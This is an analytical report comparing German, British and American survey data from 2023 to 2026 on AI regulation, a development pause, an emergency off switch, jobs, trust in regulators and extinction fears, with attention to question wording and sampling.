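In spring 2025 Bitkom asked 1,005 people by telephone about AI and the German economy. According to Bitkom's *KI-Nutzung boomt* (2025), 56 percent said that AI regulation should be loosened to make Germany more competitive. Six months earlier, 85 percent of respondents to a CDR-Initiative survey had said that further rules were important if needed. Because the two polls asked about different things, they don't establish that support for regulation fell once people thought about its economic cost.

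The two results are compatible, and they come from surveys with different samples and questions. A person could want less paperwork for companies that use translation software and also want new rules against deepfakes. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, cited both data protection law and the AI Act when he argued for looser regulation, and respondents may have had either in mind, or neither.

Bitkom's wording also presented greater competitiveness as the result of looser rules and mentioned no risk. The TÜV association's statement about safe use did the opposite, mentioning a benefit of rules but no drawback. Since Bitkom's wording made loosening sound attractive, 56 percent is a fairly modest majority.

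In other surveys, many people had hopes or fears about Germany's competitiveness but did not oppose rules. In the Bitkom survey with the question on testing, 75 percent wanted Germany to lead the world in developing and marketing AI, so at least 60 percent wanted world leadership and approval before use. In bidt's 2019 survey, 53 percent feared that Germany would fall behind, but only 14 percent of all respondents opposed more state control, so at least 39 percent had that fear and did not oppose more control. In the CDR-Initiative's survey, 61 percent agreed that AI encourages innovations that can strengthen Germany's competitiveness, so at least 46 percent must have agreed with this and also called further rules important.

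However, none of these surveys included a question in which rules would make Germany less competitive. A proper test would be to ask half the sample whether they want stricter AI rules, and the other half whether they want them even if German companies fall behind. We found no German poll from 2023 to 2025 that did this. The evidence suggests that most people want both rules and successful German AI companies, but it doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

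### A pause, worldwide rules and an off switch

The earliest German poll found on a pause in AI development is from September 2026, three and a half years after the open letter that called for one. YouGov surveyed 2,161 eligible voters for a digital policy briefing from the Süddeutsche Zeitung. *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* reports that 64 percent supported temporarily halting the development of especially powerful AI if experts seriously doubt that its risks can be adequately controlled, while 20 percent opposed this and 17 percent didn't know.

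The headline omits the condition. Someone who believes experts have the risks under control could support such a pause in principle but oppose one now. The poll therefore shows that most voters would put safety ahead of speed if experts raised the alarm, but not how many wanted an immediate halt. The question also didn't mention what other countries would do, and some people might change their minds if they expected American or Chinese companies to continue.

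Support for the pause crossed party lines, from 72 percent of Green voters to 61 percent of AfD voters. In October 2026, Forsa surveyed 1,000 people for the magazine Internationale Politik. Worldwide rules for the use of AI were very important to 70 percent, important to 19 percent and unimportant to 9 percent, dpa reported in *Umfrage*.

| | Very important |
|---|---|
| Green voters | 93 |
| AfD voters | 49 |
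| People with the Abitur | 79 |
| People with the lowest school certificate | 61 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 47 |
| Aged 60 and over | 77 |

Among AfD voters, 26 percent considered worldwide rules unimportant, compared with at most 4 percent of any other party's voters. Yet AfD supporters had been among the most pessimistic about AI in the ARD poll that March, and most of them supported a pause in September. They may object to the word "worldwide" more than to rules, given their party's hostility to international institutions, but respondents weren't asked why. Greens supporters were the most optimistic about AI in March and the keenest on worldwide rules in October, so fear of AI doesn't reliably predict what people want done about it.

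In November 2026 Bitkom reported that 92 percent wanted an emergency off switch for all AI systems. According to *manage it*, support was above 90 percent in every age group, and 85 percent wanted stricter rules for especially powerful AI. In 2025, by contrast, 56 percent had wanted looser regulation. Opinion may have shifted after the warnings and security incidents of autumn 2026, but the new question was about especially powerful AI and didn't mention competitiveness, so wording could account for much of the difference.

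The 92 percent is good evidence that very few Germans object to people being able to shut AI down. It is much weaker evidence of how strongly they want this, because the question mentioned no downsides. "All AI systems" includes spam filters and software that hospitals use to read scans, and shutting those down could do harm. The question also didn't specify who would control an off switch, what would justify using it, or how it would work on a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

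Near-unanimous answers also give little help in choosing between policies. If nine in ten people support an off switch, worldwide rules and a legal framework, the results don't show which they would want first or what drawbacks they would accept to get it. Fecher and colleagues' respondents agreed almost as widely on labels, but were sharply divided over banning political parties from using AI altogether. Bitkom could test how firm support for the off switch is by asking people if they would still want it when a false alarm could shut down their hospital's software for a day.

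## How German opinion compared with American and British opinion

Germans were less nervous about AI than Americans and Britons in every year from 2023 to 2025, and in 2025 a larger share of them trusted their own country to regulate it. Two international surveys used the same questions in all three countries, which makes them a better basis for comparison than national polls with different wording.

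The polling company Ipsos runs the AI Monitor, an annual online survey in about 30 countries. For the 2025 edition, it interviewed about 1,000 people under 75 in each of Germany, the United States and Britain in March and April (Ipsos, 2025). The 2024 edition used samples of the same size and also lists results from 2023 (Ipsos, 2024). Ipsos considers a sample of this size accurate to within 3.5 percentage points, so a gap between two countries has to exceed about 5 points (3.5 × √2) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

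*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a survey that the American Pew Research Center conducted in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Pew telephoned people in Germany and Britain. In the United States, it surveyed members of its standing panel, who are recruited from randomly drawn home addresses and answer online or by telephone. It asked 3,605 Americans about trust in March and 5,023 about their feelings towards AI in June.

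### Nervousness and excitement

Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous, make them excited, and have more benefits than drawbacks. These were separate statements, so people could agree with all three.

| Percentage agreeing | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous, 2023 | 46 | 65 | 63 |
| Nervous, 2024 | 44 | 64 | 64 |
| Nervous, 2025 | 46 | 61 | 64 |
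| Excited, 2023 | 43 | 42 | 36 |
| Excited, 2024 | 46 | 38 | 34 |
| Excited, 2025 | 45 | 37 | 38 |
| More benefits, 2023 | 42 | 46 | 37 |
| More benefits, 2024 | 47 | 46 | 39 |
| More benefits, 2025 | 49 | 43 | 42 |

The gaps between German and American attitudes to AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The gap in nervousness grew from 17 to 18 points, and the gap in excitement stayed at 7.

Germans became more positive about AI relative to the British. In 2023 Britons were slightly more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, but by 2025 Germans were 6 points ahead. The gap shifted by 10 points, and chance alone would usually shift it by no more than about 7. Most of the shift came from Germany, where the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose by 7 points. The German lead in excitement also grew, from 1 point to 8, which is near the limit of what chance would usually produce.

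The only 2026 figures found from the AI Monitor are British. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62 percent of Britons were nervous about AI, about as many as the year before, but only 29 percent were excited about it, down from 37 percent. It isn't clear whether German excitement fell too. Bitkom's poll that spring found a five-point fall in the share of Germans who saw AI as an opportunity, but it didn't measure excitement.

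In its *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people to choose one answer about how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The table gives the results.

| Percentage | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 29 | 39 | 50 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 53 | 46 | 38 |
| More excited than concerned | 17 | 13 | 10 |
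| Trust own country to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 57 | 44 |
| Trust the EU to regulate AI effectively | 71 | 56 | 43 |

Germans were again the least worried, but they weren't enthusiastic. Most chose the middle answer. Similarly, most of Allensbach's respondents in 2026 associated AI with both opportunities and risks. Among people who took a side, 63 percent of Germans (29 of 46), 75 percent of Britons and 83 percent of Americans were mainly concerned.

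### Jobs

Opinion in the three countries was much closer on jobs. In 2025 Ipsos asked people how AI would affect the job market over the next three to five years, and asked those with a job how it would affect their own job over the same period.

| Percentage expecting | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better job market | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| A worse job market | 38 | 42 | 43 |
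| Their own job to get better | 28 | 30 | 33 |
| Their own job to get worse | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| AI to replace their current job within five years | 19 | 25 | 26 |

Only the gaps in the last row are larger than 5 points. They are probably real, because Germans were also the least likely to expect replacement in 2023 (19 percent, against 28 percent in both other countries) and in 2024 (21 percent, against 28 percent in Britain and 24 percent in the United States). The chart in the 2024 edition shows 52 percent for the United States, but this is almost certainly an error, since the 2025 edition gives 24 percent for the same year.

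The share of Germans expecting the job market to get worse rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 38 percent in 2025, while the American share went from 45 to 43 percent. The gap narrowed from 12 points to 5, but both the German rise and the narrowing are about as large as chance alone could produce. In all three countries, as in the German national polls, people were far more worried about the job market than about their own jobs.

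### Trust in government

Pew and Ipsos both found that Germans had the most trust in their own authorities to regulate AI and Americans the least, but Pew's figures were 13 to 21 points higher. When Ipsos asked in 2025 whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, 49 percent of Germans, 39 percent of Britons and 31 percent of Americans agreed. Pew named the country instead of its government, which may have led people to think of courts and agencies as well as the politicians in office. Germany was also between governments when Ipsos asked, after the February 2025 election and before the new cabinet took office in May.

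Pew's finding that 70 percent of Germans had "some" trust (48 percent) or "a lot" (22 percent) is almost the reverse of KIRA's from April 2023, when 72.4 percent had little or no trust in the state to regulate AI adequately. Trust may have risen, but the questions differ too much to show it. KIRA's also asked about controlling the risks of AI, a more demanding standard than regulating its use. Pew's result makes it harder to argue that Germans generally distrust the state on AI, but Ipsos' 49 percent is a reason not to call them confident.

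Trust also depends partly on who governs. Poushter and colleagues report that, under a Republican president, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The Republican figure was still 16 points below the German average.

Support for mandatory AI disclosure was similar in the three countries, despite their differences in trust and nervousness. Ipsos found that 79 percent of Germans and Americans and 82 percent of Britons thought products and services using AI should have to disclose it.

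### Extinction and the pace of development

Neither survey included a question on human extinction or on how fast AI is developing. The closest international question found was in another Ipsos survey, which covered 34 countries. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that an average of 27 percent thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year. "Problems" could mean something far milder than extinction, and the average doesn't give separate figures for Germany, the United States and Britain.

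National polls allow a rough comparison between Germany and the United States. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two months later, Bitkom reported that 49 percent of Germans feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. Americans may well be more afraid, which would fit the joint surveys, but the 24-point gap probably exaggerates the difference. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to survival, which is less specific than extinction, and its total includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned. In a 2023 KIRA survey, 58.4 percent of Germans named a super-AI that could threaten humanity. That question was closer to Quinnipiac's wording but more than three years older.

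AP-NORC found in October 2026 that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's September poll, 64 percent of German voters supported a pause. The two results are not equivalent, because YouGov's question was about a pause if experts had serious doubts, and Americans who think AI is developing too fast could still oppose a pause. We found no German question on whether AI is developing too fast, and no British result close enough to compare on either subject.

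### Why Germans were less worried

Ipsos found that nervousness about AI did not depend mostly on the median age of a country's population. It suggested three other explanations: trust in government, worries about specific harms such as a worse job market and more disinformation, and expectations for the economy.

Of the three publics, Germans trusted regulators the most and were the least nervous about AI, which is consistent with trust reducing nervousness. Ipsos thought that low trust could account for some of the high nervousness in the United States. Individuals' answers also give some support, as Poushter and colleagues found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. However, liking AI may lead people to trust regulators, rather than the other way round.

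In the 30 countries covered by the 2025 AI Monitor, people tended to be more excited about AI where trust was higher. The correlation, calculated from Ipsos' published percentages, is about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The link fits Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which describes Southeast Asian countries as both the most optimistic and the most trusting of their governments. The correlation between trust and nervousness is only about 0.04. In Japan, for example, trust was 32 percent, about as low as in the United States, but only 29 percent of people were nervous. Trust could therefore help explain why Germans were more excited than Americans, but it does little to explain why they were less nervous.

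In 2025 Germans were 18 points less likely than Americans to feel nervous about AI. Worries about specific harms differed too little to explain much of this gap. Germans were only 5 points less likely to expect AI to worsen the job market and 6 points less likely to expect it to increase disinformation online.

The three countries differ even less in their economic expectations. In 2025, 28 percent of Germans, 28 percent of Americans and 24 percent of Britons thought AI would improve their country's economy. Britons were the least likely to expect AI to harm it (23 percent, against 28 percent of Germans), yet the share who were nervous about AI was 15 points higher in Britain than in Germany.

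Germans were already 17 points less nervous about AI than Americans and 19 points less nervous than Britons in 2023, when the EU AI Act, which might have reassured them, was still a proposal. The Act also applies in Ireland, where 49 percent trusted their government to regulate AI, the same share as in Germany, but 64 percent were nervous, as many as in the United States. Ipsos surveyed only about 500 people in Ireland, but an 18-point difference from Germany is far too large to be chance. Trust in the EU also varied among countries covered by the Act. In Pew's survey, 71 percent of Germans trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 47 percent of French people and 38 percent of Greeks.

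Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the gaps either, as far as these surveys measured it. Germans were the most likely of the three to tell Pew they had heard a lot about AI (51 percent, against 47 percent of Americans and 41 percent of Britons), but the least likely to tell Ipsos they understood it well. Similar shares of Germans and Americans, 40 and 39 percent, thought AI had already profoundly changed their daily lives. Perceived change is only a rough measure of how much people use AI, so comparing usage directly could still reveal a difference.

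### Translation, media and samples

Five of the six countries with the most nervous respondents in the 2025 AI Monitor were mainly English-speaking: Australia, Canada, the United States, Ireland and Britain. One possible reason is the word "nervous". If the German questionnaire used *nervös*, which can suggest restlessness more than worry, some worried Germans may have disagreed with the statement.

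The small gaps on jobs and disinformation give this explanation some support, since those questions didn't depend on the word "nervous". Italians were also among the less nervous in Ipsos' survey, at 44 percent, but among the most concerned in Pew's, at 50 percent. Translation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pew's question used "concerned" and Germans were still less worried than Americans and Britons. Ipsos could measure the effect by giving each half of its German sample a different translation.

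English-speaking countries also share news, films and social media, so media coverage could produce the same pattern. Neither survey measured which reports about AI people had seen. Testing this would require comparing coverage in each country and checking whether people who saw more alarming reports were more worried.

Online sampling is a weaker alternative explanation for the differences between the countries. The AI Monitor leaves out people who are offline or over 74 in all three countries, and Pew's survey, which could reach them, produced the same order. Pew's methods may have exaggerated the German–American gap, because only Americans could answer online and people tend to give somewhat more positive answers to a live interviewer. This doesn't affect the 10-point gap in concern between Germans and Britons, because Pew surveyed both by telephone.

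Recruitment can also affect comparisons between countries when every interview is online. For *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), a 21-country survey commissioned by Google, Ipsos recruited German and British respondents through online panels and river sampling, which invites people while they browse the web. The American respondents came from KnowledgePanel, whose members are recruited at random by post. A gap between Germans and Americans in that survey could partly reflect who took part, even if the questions were identical.
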